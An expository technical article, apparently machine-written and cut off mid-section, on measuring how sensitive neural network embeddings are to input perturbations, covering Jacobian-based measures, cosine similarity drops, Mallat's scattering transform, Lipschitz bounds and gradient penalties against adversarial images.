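# Sensitivity Analysis of Learned Representations as a Test of Robustness to Input Manipulation

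## How the sensitivity of a representation is measured

Sensitivity analysis tests a deep neural network by altering its input and measuring how far the input's representation moves. The representation, or embedding, is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the network computes from an input such as a picture, a recording or a sentence. A tester can read it from the network's output or from a hidden layer. Researchers commonly take a large move as a sign that the network is fragile.

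The sensitivity of embeddings matters because many systems use embeddings as their only input. For example, an image search service stores an embedding of every picture in its collection and answers a query by finding the stored embeddings nearest to the query's embedding. A trained network that supplies embeddings to other systems is called an encoder.

When someone sends a photograph through a messaging app, the app compresses the file, which slightly alters nearly every pixel, but the recipient sees the same picture. ResNet-50, a widely used image encoder, converts the photograph from 150,528 numbers (the red, green and blue values of a 224 by 224 pixel grid) into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. An image search that compares embeddings will find much the same pictures for the compressed copy as for the original if their embeddings are close together, but may return entirely different results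 if the embeddings are far apart.

A perturbation is any change to an input, such as compression, noise, blur or the rewording of a sentence. An encoder is invariant to a perturbation if the perturbation leaves its output unchanged. A system is robust if it still gives correct results when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Invariance and robustness do not always occur together. An encoder that mapped every photograph to the same vector would be perfectly invariant but useless, and an embedding can move a long way in a direction that has no effect on the search results. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether low sensitivity goes with robustness.

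### Older measures of disturbance

Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, takes the idea from signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with measuring, cleaning and transmitting signals. Engineers in this field have long studied how noise affects their methods. Their most familiar measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. They usually state it in decibels, so a ratio of 100 is 20 decibels.

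A linear filter computes each output value as a weighted sum of input values. If the input noise is independent from one sample to the next and has variance s², the output noise has variance s² times the sum of the squared weights. This sum is called the noise gain. A filter that averages four neighbouring samples has four weights of 1/4, so its noise gain is 1/4 and it reduces the noise variance to a quarter. A filter that subtracts each sample from the next has weights of 1 and −1, so it doubles the variance.

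Numerical analysts use the condition number, which is the largest possible ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input. With a condition number of 10, a 1% error in the input can cause an error of up to 10% in the output. Statisticians use Frank Hampel's influence function, which measures how a small amount of contamination at a chosen value affects an estimate. As that value moves away from the rest of the sample, the effect grows without limit for the mean but levels off for the median, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

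All of these measure how far an output moves when something disturbs the input, but the disturbances differ. The noise gain concerns typical random noise, and the condition number concerns the most damaging error of a given size. Neural network researchers have kept this distinction, using average-case sensitivity for the response to a typical random perturbation and worst-case sensitivity for the response to the most damaging perturbation of the same size. An adversarial perturbation is the result of deliberately searching for that most damaging change to cause the greatest error.

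### Two ways to score an embedding

Chen's general formulation begins with an input x, an encoder g and a transformation T that alters the input. One common approach compares the two embeddings directly and reports

M(g(x), g(T(x))),

where M is some metric of similarity or difference. Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve added to every input value, is a frequent choice for T. It is far from the only one: Chen also counts the case where T passes an image through a network that compresses and rebuilds it. The other common approach needs no altered copy. It takes a loss ℓ, a number that training lowers and that is large when the network's output is far from some target, and reports the length of its gradient, ‖∇ℓ(g(x))‖. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss, and its length is the gradient norm.

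In Chen's framework, such a score serves as a test statistic. The tester compares it with a threshold to decide, for instance, whether an image is real or AI-generated. A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases, so researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which is computed over all thresholds. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

For M the usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

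cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so an embedding that doubles in length without changing direction still scores 1 against the original. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) use it to compare embeddings of chest X-rays before and after noise, brightness changes and deliberate attacks. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the similarity drop, which is 0 when the embedding's direction has not changed.

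### The Jacobian, and where to take a gradient

The encoder's Jacobian J connects the two approaches. It is the matrix of partial derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. For a small enough perturbation δ, the embedding changes by approximately Jδ.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, use the Jacobian to measure average-case sensitivity. Suppose δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate. On squaring the length of Jδ and averaging, the cross terms vanish, because the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in another, and what remains is

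E‖Jδ‖² = s² ‖J‖_F².

Here ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. For a linear filter with a single output, the entries of J are the filter's weights, and the formula reduces to the noise gain.

Another norm of J, the spectral norm, measures worst-case sensitivity at a single point. It is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector. The Lipschitz constant extends this measure to a region, or to all inputs, and is the largest ratio of output change to input change there. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) assumes that the main body of a language model has such a constant K, which implies that noise δ on the input vectors can move the hidden state by at most K‖δ‖. The typical movement may be far smaller.

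The gradient norm raises a question of place. Chen's formula puts the gradient at the embedding g(x). A gradient there shows how the loss responds when the embedding moves, and contains no information on whether a change to the photograph would move the embedding in the first place. For that, one has to carry the gradient back through the encoder. By the chain rule of calculus,

gradient at the input = Jᵀ × gradient at the embedding,

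where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. An encoder with large Jacobian entries can turn a modest gradient at the embedding into a steep one at the pixels.

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector from a table, called its token embedding. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so there is no gradient with respect to the words themselves. The token embeddings are the earliest point at which a gradient exists, and Chen's worked examples on harmful prompts take it there, even though the general formula uses g(x). Token embeddings enter at the bottom of the network and are different from the embedding of a whole sentence, which usually comes out near the top.

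The gradient at a hidden layer reflects only the layers above it. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) writes the Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer as the product of the Jacobians of the layers along the way, so moving the point of measurement by one layer adds or removes a factor. The gradient also depends on the scale of the activations. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which bring vectors to a standard length, and according to *DNT* (2025) the Jacobian of such a layer shrinks as the incoming vector grows. If the incoming activations double, the gradient passing back through the layer roughly halves, though the layer's output barely changes. Raw gradient norms from two layers, or from two models, are therefore hard to compare. Even at the input, rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 divides the gradient norm by 255.

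### From the Jacobian to the similarity drop

The similarity drop under small noise follows from the same matrix. Write a for the embedding g(x) and Δ for the amount by which a perturbation moves it. Part of Δ points along a and merely lengthens or shortens the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. The matrix P = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² removes that part and leaves PΔ, the part at right angles to a. When Δ is small, the angle between the old embedding and the new one is about ‖PΔ‖/‖a‖. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so the similarity drop is about

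‖PΔ‖² / (2‖a‖²).

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives this expression by expanding the cosine as a Taylor series, in which all the first-order terms cancel. The paper is about removing layers or weights from language models, but the algebra applies to any small change in a vector.

It remains to put in the noise. For small δ the movement Δ is about Jδ, and the averaging step from Novak and colleagues, with PJ in place of J, yields

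expected similarity drop ≈ s² ‖PJ‖_F² / (2 ‖g(x)‖²).

The expected drop is half the reciprocal of a signal-to-noise ratio. The numerator on the right-hand side is the power of the noise that reaches the embedding, excluding the component along the embedding itself, and ‖g(x)‖² is the power of the signal.

The drop in similarity scales with s², not s, because similarity has its maximum, 1, at zero noise, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum. Halving the noise therefore cuts the drop to a quarter. The derivative of the similarity at the clean input cannot measure sensitivity, because it is zero for every smooth encoder with a nonzero embedding, however fragile.

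For example, let the encoder be the two-dimensional map f(x) = Ax with A = diag(1, 10), which keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by ten. Take the input x = (1, 0) and noise with s = 0.01. The Jacobian J is A, and the embedding is (1, 0), which has length 1. P deletes the first coordinate, so PJ = diag(0, 10), which has a squared Frobenius norm of 100. The formula therefore gives an expected drop of 0.0001 × 100 / 2 = 0.005. The exact average is about 0.0049, so the approximation is good at this noise level.

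If the input moves to (0, 1) while the encoder and the noise stay the same, the embedding becomes (0, 10). P now deletes the second coordinate, so the squared norm of PJ falls to 1, while the squared length of the embedding rises to 100. The expected drop is 0.0000005, ten thousand times smaller than before. The expected squared distance between the clean and noisy embeddings is 0.0101 at both inputs, so the encoder is equally sensitive at both when measured by distance, but much less sensitive at (0, 1) when measured by angle. A sensitivity score therefore depends on the encoder, the input and the metric.

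The norm of the loss gradient at the input depends on the same matrix A, but only through the one output direction that affects the loss, whereas the similarity drop adds up all output directions except the one along the embedding. Suppose a loss has gradient (1, 0) at the embedding. Multiplying by Aᵀ gives an input gradient of (1, 0), with norm 1. If the gradient at the embedding is instead (0, 1), the input gradient is (0, 10), with norm 10. Both losses are equally steep at the embedding, and the similarity drop is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the loss. A low gradient norm can therefore occur with a large similarity drop, and the reverse can also happen.

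The forward and backward views agree when averaged over random directions. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) proves that the squared norm of a gradient propagated backwards has the same distribution as the squared norm of a perturbation propagated forwards. This is because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, the factors by which they stretch vectors along their principal directions. A real loss, however, supplies a particular direction, and agreement on average does not guarantee agreement in that direction.

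These quantities can be computed without the whole matrix, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes per image for ResNet-50. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) estimates the Frobenius norm by multiplying the Jacobian by random vectors, which standard software can do without storing the Jacobian. The study also added small noise and measured the change directly. In every task, both estimates were lower for a model trained with noisy images than for one trained without them.

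### How small the noise has to be

The derivation assumes that the noise is small. In the two-dimensional example, when s is raised to 0.1, the formula predicts a drop of 0.5, but the true average drop is about 0.21. This error comes entirely from the curvature of the cosine, because the encoder in the example is linear. A deep network is itself nonlinear, and in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how soon that nonlinearity appears as the noise grows.

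One study tested seven trained image encoders on 1,000 photographs, with each photograph perturbed along 2,048 random directions at increasing sizes. The recorded value was the size at which the change in the embedding first differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%, in squared length or in direction. Sizes were measured in gray levels, the steps from 0 to 255 in which ordinary image files store brightness. The median was 0.05 gray levels for CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and 0.31 for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The medians for the other five fell between these. Saving an image rounds pixel values to whole gray levels, which introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels, so for most of these encoders the linear prediction fails at a perturbation no larger than the rounding error.

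Past that point, the Jacobian can underestimate or overestimate how far the embedding moves. Along random directions, the embedding at first moved farther than predicted. The median squared movement peaked at 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50 and 8.0 times for CLIP, and it fell below the prediction only at larger sizes, between 4 and 20 gray levels. Along the single most sensitive direction, the squared movement was below the prediction from the start, and at about one gray level it was at most 3.2% of the predicted value.

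Tests in practice use perturbations well beyond these sizes. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), an audit of detectors that score an image by its similarity to a noisy copy, uses noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.3 on a scale where white is 1. The smallest of these is about 2.5 gray levels, about eight times the departure size that Szymkowiak and colleagues found for a small version of DINOv2. A drop in similarity at that noise level is still a valid measurement, but it should not be expected to match a value calculated from the Jacobian.

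Loss gradients have the same limit. ODIN, a method for spotting images unlike those in the training data, shifts every image by 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient to raise the classifier's confidence. When Szymkowiak and colleagues checked four classifiers, the change in log confidence had the right sign in at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of what the gradient predicted.

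A small Jacobian can also give a false impression of stability. Training ResNet-50 on adversarially perturbed images (adversarial training) cut the mean squared movement predicted by its Jacobian by a factor of about 1,700 at the strongest setting, but the range of perturbation sizes over which the prediction held did not grow. Beyond that range, the actual squared movement reached 658 times the predicted value, so the Jacobian alone would have greatly overstated the gain in stability at those sizes.

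### The choices behind every test

A sensitivity test requires choosing a perturbation, a layer, a metric and an outcome to check the score against, and each choice can reverse the conclusion.

Which encoder appears more fragile depends on the perturbation. Mansur and colleagues tested four encoders for chest X-rays, each with a small classifier on top that predicted 14 diseases. Under strong Gaussian noise, the AUROC for I-JEPA, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, fell from 0.65 to 0.54, while the AUROC for CheXWorld, which was trained on X-rays, fell only from 0.58 to 0.57. When they more than doubled the brightness, I-JEPA lost only 0.02 and CheXWorld lost 0.08. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack. The Jacobians that Szymkowiak and colleagues computed imply that a perturbation along the most sensitive direction moves an embedding 130 to 220 times as far as a random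 one of equal size.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the layer at which it is measured. He and colleagues found that removing a single layer from a language model left its hidden vectors with high cosine similarity to the originals almost everywhere except at the first and last layers. The model's next-token probabilities, computed from those same vectors, shifted far more. In Mistral-7B, removing eight feed-forward layers lowered the average score from 69.3 to 64.3 on multiple-choice tests and from 22.3 to 0.8 on tasks that require the model to write an answer. These experiments changed the network rather than its input, but a tester who changed the input and measured similarity only at a hidden layer could also miss a large change in the output. Novak and colleagues found a related problem in image classifiers, where the Jacobian of the class probabilities predicted test performance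 better than the Jacobian of the raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) derives an exact formula for the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the final hidden state. It is the sum over all tokens of the token's squared probability times the squared distance between its vector and the probability-weighted mean vector. When nearly all the probability is on one token, the mean is close to that token's vector and the sum is close to zero. A confident model therefore scores as insensitive at this last step, and the score doesn't measure how the earlier layers responded to the text.

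Cosine similarity is the conventional metric, but others are also used. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses the smallest cosine similarity between any two edited versions of an image, whereas noise-based detectors average over several draws. Other measures compare the embeddings of two whole datasets. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) applied dozens of image edits to search queries, ran the searches with commercial and open encoders, and counted how often they returned a picture of the wrong category. They then checked how closely the ranking of edits by each measure matched their ranking by failures. The plain distance between original and altered embeddings had almost no rank correlation with failure (−0.03), while Mahalanobis distance, which gives more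 weight to movement in directions where embeddings ordinarily vary little, reached 0.67.

That result needs some caution because De Silva and colleagues tried each edit at only one strength, and several edits blend two or more pictures, which makes it less clear that the content stays the same. They also measured Mahalanobis distance from the overall distribution of embeddings but plain distance from the original image, so the two measures differ in their reference point as well as their weighting. Still, the individual cases fit the general picture. Some blending methods moved the embeddings a long way but caused few failures. Adversarial perturbations caused more failures in the encoder OpenCLIP than in Amazon's Titan, even though OpenCLIP's embeddings stayed closer to the originals. The failures depended on the direction of the movement, which plain distance ignores.

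The outcome measure is the choice that testers most easily skip, since a similarity score looks complete without one. Mansur and colleagues included one, the AUROC of the disease classifier, and it did not always change in step with similarity. In the brightness and contrast tests, similarity was often lowest at the first of four settings, down to 0.39 for CheXWorld, while AUROC kept falling through to the fourth. The first setting multiplies brightness by 0.3, or contrast by 0.2, which is a severe change, although the paper calls it the mildest. The four settings actually run from strong reduction to strong increase, but even on that reading the two measures differ on which end of the scale is more harmful. The classifier is also an unreliable check on the embeddings. Its AUROC on untouched images was between 0.58 and 0.65, so close to 0.5 that it had little room to fall, whatever happened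 to the embeddings. For one encoder it rose slightly under heavy noise, which Mansur and colleagues attribute to chance in a sample of 1,000 images.

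## The scattering transform, a representation with a proved limit on its sensitivity

A sensitivity test covers only the inputs and perturbations that the tester tried. For a few representations, mathematicians can prove a limit on sensitivity that holds for every input. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Stéphane Mallat, 2011) proves such a limit for the scattering transform, which turns a sound or an image into a list of numbers much as a neural network does, but with fixed filters instead of trained ones.

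### Why Fourier magnitudes are unstable

Mallat wanted a representation that ignores shifts, since a word spoken a second later is still the same word. The magnitudes of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into pure tones, are a simple example. A shift changes each tone's phase (its position in its cycle) but not its magnitude.

The magnitudes change a lot, however, under slight stretching, which is just as common in speech and handwriting. Stretching a recording by 1% lowers every frequency by about 1%, so a tone at 100 Hz moves by 1 Hz and a tone at 4,000 Hz moves by 40 Hz. If each tone lasts a tenth of a second, its line in the spectrum is roughly 10 Hz wide, because the width of a line is about one divided by the duration. The 100 Hz line still overlaps its original almost entirely, but the 4,000 Hz line has moved by four times its width and hardly overlaps its original. For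 the 4,000 Hz tone, the distance between the old and new magnitudes is about √2 times the length of the original magnitude vector, as large as for two unrelated tones of equal strength.

Halving the stretch barely reduces the distance, because a shift of 20 Hz also separates the lines. At higher frequencies, even smaller stretches separate them. Therefore, no single constant multiple of the stretch can bound the distance for all signals. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013) makes the same argument with harmonic sounds, whose energy lies at multiples of a base frequency. After a small stretch, the low multiples still overlap their original positions, but the high ones do not.

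The remedy is to measure energy in bands that widen in proportion to their frequency. With eight bands per octave, the band around 4,000 Hz is about 500 Hz wide and the band around 100 Hz is about 12.5 Hz wide, so a 1% stretch moves a tone at either frequency by only 8% of the band's width. Speech engineers already used such bands, but according to Andén and Mallat they kept to windows of about 25 milliseconds because averaging over longer ones lost too much information. The scattering transform recovers the information lost in averaging.

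### How the transform works

The transform begins by filtering the signal with wavelets, which are short oscillations that die away on both sides. Compressing or stretching one wavelet ψ produces a family of wavelets, each of which responds to a different band of frequencies. For images, the family also includes rotated copies, so each wavelet responds to detail of a certain size and orientation.

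The filtered signal still moves when the input moves. Averaging it over time would remove that dependence but leave nothing, because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel. The transform therefore takes the modulus (the absolute value of a complex number) before averaging. The wavelets are complex-valued, and the modulus removes the rapid oscillation and keeps its envelope, the slowly changing strength of the signal in that band. Writing ⋆ for filtering and φ for an averaging window, the first-order coefficients are

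S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ.

Shifts much shorter than the window hardly affect them. The averaging also erases any variation in the envelope, so the transform treats each envelope as a new signal and repeats the procedure:

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ.

For example, tones at 4,000 and 4,010 Hz fall in the same band, and their combined loudness rises and falls ten times a second. With a one-second window, S₁ records little more than the average loudness in the band. A second wavelet, tuned to about 10 Hz, detects the variation.

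The repetition could continue indefinitely, but on ordinary images little is left after two rounds. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, measured the energy (the sum of squares) of the coefficients on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. At the largest window size, the first layer held 73% of the energy, the second 22% and the third under 4%. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026), however, cites a proof that for some inputs the energy decays arbitrarily slowly from layer to layer.

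### The limit under added noise

Mallat's first guarantee is that the transform is non-expansive. For any two signals x and y,

‖S(x) − S(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Adding noise to an input moves its scattering embedding by at most the norm of the noise. The transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 across all inputs, so this limit covers adversarial perturbations as well as random ones.

The proof uses two facts. The filters' squared responses add up to 1 at each frequency, so filtering preserves the total energy of the difference between two signals. The modulus cannot increase a difference, because ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b| for any complex numbers a and b. Let D be the distance between the two signals' envelopes entering a layer, O the distance between the averages the layer outputs, and D′ the distance between the envelopes it passes on. Then O² + D′² ≤ D². Summing over all layers shows that the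 squared distances between the outputs total at most ‖x − y‖². The wavelets that Bruna and Mallat used in their experiments can lose up to a quarter of the energy at some frequencies but never add any, so the guarantee still holds.

Mallat proves that, for suitable wavelets, the full transform preserves length, ‖S(x)‖ = ‖x‖, so its stability cannot come from giving every input the same output. Together, the two results limit how much the similarity can drop. If the noise is r times as long as the signal, with r below 1, the drop is at most 1 − √(1 − r²). At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, r is 0.1 and the drop is at most about 0.005.

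Preserving length does not keep all signals apart. Reversing the sign of a recording leaves every coefficient unchanged except the plain average of the signal, because the modulus ignores sign. This loss is harmless for most purposes, but the guarantee does not rule out harmful ones.

### The limit under deformation

The second guarantee concerns stretching and warping. Let d be the greatest distance by which a deformation moves any point, s the greatest local stretch, T the length of the averaging window and m the number of layers. For smooth deformations of signals of limited extent, Bruna and Mallat give the bound as

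‖S(deformed x) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (d/T + s).

The full theorem requires s to be at most 1/2. It also multiplies s by a logarithmic factor and adds a term for how abruptly the stretch changes from place to place. When a one-second recording is stretched by 1%, no point needs to move more than 0.01 seconds. With a one-second window, the bracket is therefore at most 0.02, whether the energy lies at 100 Hz or 4,000 Hz.

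The term d/T comes from the averaging, which blurs small displacements. The term s comes from the wavelets. Filtering a stretched recording gives nearly the same result as stretching a filtered one, because each band is wide enough to absorb the change in frequency. Taking the modulus before or after the stretch makes no difference. Each layer adds another small discrepancy, which is why the bound includes the factor m.

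This guarantee is weaker than the one for noise because the theorem proves that a constant C exists but gives no value for it. The theorem therefore shows that the movement shrinks in proportion to the deformation, but not how far a particular recording's embedding will move.

Only the second guarantee, stability to deformation, depends on the choice of wavelets. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* notes that the noise limit holds for many other filters and nonlinearities, but proves that deformation stability fails when the frequency bands are thinner than those of wavelets. Curvelets and shearlets, which image analysts use to capture fine edges, have such bands. An arbitrarily small smooth deformation can push high-frequency energy from one band into the next, and the instability appears in the first layer. With these filters, the transform is stable to deformation only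 for inputs with limited fine detail.

### Digits, textures and later uses

Bruna and Mallat tested the transform as input to a classifier. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, a support vector machine classifier given two layers of scattering coefficients had an error rate of 0.43%. A trained convolutional network had an error rate of 0.53%, though the comparison excluded networks trained on artificially deformed copies of the images. With only 300 training images, the error rate was 4.7% for scattering with a simpler classifier and 7.18% for the network. On CUReT, which contains photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewing angles, the error rate was 0.2% with scattering, compared with 1% with the Fourier spectrum.

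Fourier magnitudes computed over small windows provide the fairest comparison for checking the theory, since they also ignore small shifts but are not stable under deformation. On the full MNIST set they gave an error rate of 0.8%, against 0.62% for one layer of scattering and 0.43% for two. About half of the improvement came from the second layer, which adds information as well as being stable. The digits differed through natural variation in handwriting, and nobody attacked the classifier, so the experiment supports the idea that deformation stability is useful for recognition but does not measure robustness to manipulation. Bruna and Mallat acknowledged that objects in photographs vary in more complex ways than shifts, rotations and small warps, and suggested training further layers on top of the scattering coefficients.

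Andén and Mallat applied the transform to musical genres and speech sounds, and others have since used it in quantum chemistry and cosmology. In 2026 it serves mostly as a ready-made set of features. *The Shape of Eccentricity* (2026) uses it to classify signals from binaries (pairs of orbiting bodies) with elongated orbits. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) proposes it as a baseline for estimating uncertainty on images. However, *A useful representation of TESS light curves* (2026) found that, for brightness records from a space telescope, a few thousand scattering coefficients kept only marginally more information about the shape of a record than a smaller representation that takes less computation.

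Invariance can also be a drawback. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) addresses tasks that need an output for every position in an image, where averaging discards information the tasks require. *WaveScat* (2026) combines scattering with features from a trained speech network to detect synthetic speech, and cites the transform's robustness to added noise as an advantage. The theorem limits how far noise can move the scattering coefficients, but it does not limit the effect of noise on the trained features or the detector's errors.

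### Multiplying the gains of a trained network

The layer-by-layer argument also applies to trained networks but gives a much weaker result. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, bounded the gain (the Lipschitz constant) of each layer and multiplied the bounds. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then sets negative values to zero (ReLU). Since ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, the layer's gain is at most the spectral norm of the matrix.

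For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bounds on the eight weight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, whereas in the scattering transform every factor is at most 1. Suppose that AlexNet's score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score by 10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The product then guarantees that the classification won't change only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single gray level is a perturbation of length 0.0039.

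Such a large product does not show that the network is fragile either. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not imply that any exist. The product also depends on an arbitrary scale, because multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any classification.

The product is loose mainly because the layers rarely all stretch the same change in the input by their maximum amounts. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a gain of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every vector unchanged, which is a gain of 1. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz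 regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated that when these directions are random and each wide layer has one dominant direction, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every ReLU step, or roughly 100 for five weight layers.

They also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For networks with only two inputs, however, they could closely approximate the true value by searching a fine grid of points. The table compares this estimate with the product and with SeqLip, their improved bound, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs to allow for misalignment.

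| Weight layers | Product of gains | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From four layers to ten, the product grew almost 600-fold while the grid-search value less than tripled, so the product went from five times too large to over 1,100 times too large. SeqLip tightened the bound, but on a version of AlexNet it only reduced it from 36 million to 5.5 million.

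In deeper networks, the product is too large to be useful in practice. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product for ResNet-50 was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm at any of 200,000 photographs. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training, so much of its size comes from the number of layers rather than from what the network has learned. Two networks with very different true sensitivities could easily have similar products, and the less sensitive network could have the larger product.

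The product remains in use because it takes little computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but criticises it for ignoring that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Another approach is to restrict the weights during training to keep the product small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with up to 145 million parameters. Standard attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, can double the bound at every layer even when the block has a gain of 1, and 50 doublings give a factor of about 10¹⁵. The study modifies both components to keep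 their gains at 1, but this works only while the activations stay within a set size. Beyond that size, the bound for a deep transformer can again become extremely large.

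## Loss gradients and the damage done by adversarial images

Multiplying the gains of a network's layers gives a limit that holds for every input, but the limit is far too loose to use. It is more practical to measure how steeply the loss rises around one image at a time, usually with the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Researchers were trying to reduce such gradients in training about twenty years before they began to study adversarial images.

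### Penalties on sensitivity in training

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, trained networks to minimise the usual error plus a second term, computed from the Jacobian, that is large when small changes in the input alter the output. They named the method double backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing gradients, and a penalty on a gradient requires running it twice. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, write the objective in the form

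ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₂,

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient with respect to the input, ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) aimed to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set. They reasoned that a network generalises better if small changes to an input do not change its output. LeCun later described double backpropagation as making networks smoother and therefore more robust to small distortions. Generalisation and robustness are different benefits, however, and in some later experiments one improved while the other got worse.

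A related penalty applies to embeddings and needs no labels. An auto-encoder pairs an encoder g with a decoder r, which rebuilds the input from the embedding. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added the encoder's Jacobian to the training objective. With squared reconstruction error, the objective is

‖x − r(g(x))‖² + λ‖J(x)‖_F².

The reconstruction term stops the encoder from ignoring its input altogether. Rifai and colleagues found that the embedding stayed sensitive to changes in the directions in which real examples vary and became less sensitive to changes in most others.

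For an encoder with a single layer of sigmoid units, h = σ(Wx + b), the penalty works out as

‖J‖_F² = Σⱼ [hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)]² Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ².

Training can make sigmoid units less sensitive to the input by shrinking the weights W, or by pushing the units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. A unit near 0 or 1 hardly responds to a tiny change in the input, but a larger change can still switch it to the other extreme. This flatness can make a classifier look more robust than it is, a problem known as gradient masking.

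Adding random noise to the training inputs penalizes average-case sensitivity, much as the contractive penalty does. With a squared-error loss, averaging over noise of standard deviation s adds s²‖J‖_F² to the loss, plus a term containing second derivatives. Bishop (1995), in *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*, showed that the second-derivative term can be dropped when training.

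### How much an attack can raise the loss

An adversary does not leave the perturbation to chance. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about ∇ₓℓ·δ, and the adversary picks the δ that makes this product as large as possible within some limit on size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues express the result as a lemma. If the p-norm of δ is at most e, the greatest possible increase in the loss is, to first order,

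e‖∇ₓℓ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. When the limit applies to the ordinary length of δ (p = 2), the best δ points along the gradient, and the loss rises by e times the gradient's length. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately (p = ∞), the best δ moves every value by e, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The loss then rises by e times ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

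If the gradient is (3, −4) and e = 0.1, the best perturbation under the length limit is (0.06, −0.08), which raises the loss by 0.5. Under the per-value limit, it is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.7.

The lemma also links the old penalties to adversarial training. If a network trains on the average of its losses on the original and attacked images, its objective is approximately ℓ + (e/2)‖∇ₓℓ‖_q. For small e, double backpropagation is therefore equivalent to training on images attacked under a length limit, although Drucker and Le Cun did not design it with adversarial attacks in mind.

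### Gradient norms compared with real attacks

Since the lemma is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They trained many convolutional networks with the same six-layer design but different types and strengths of protection. Some used a gradient penalty, some trained on images from a single-step attack, and others trained on images from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a series of small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

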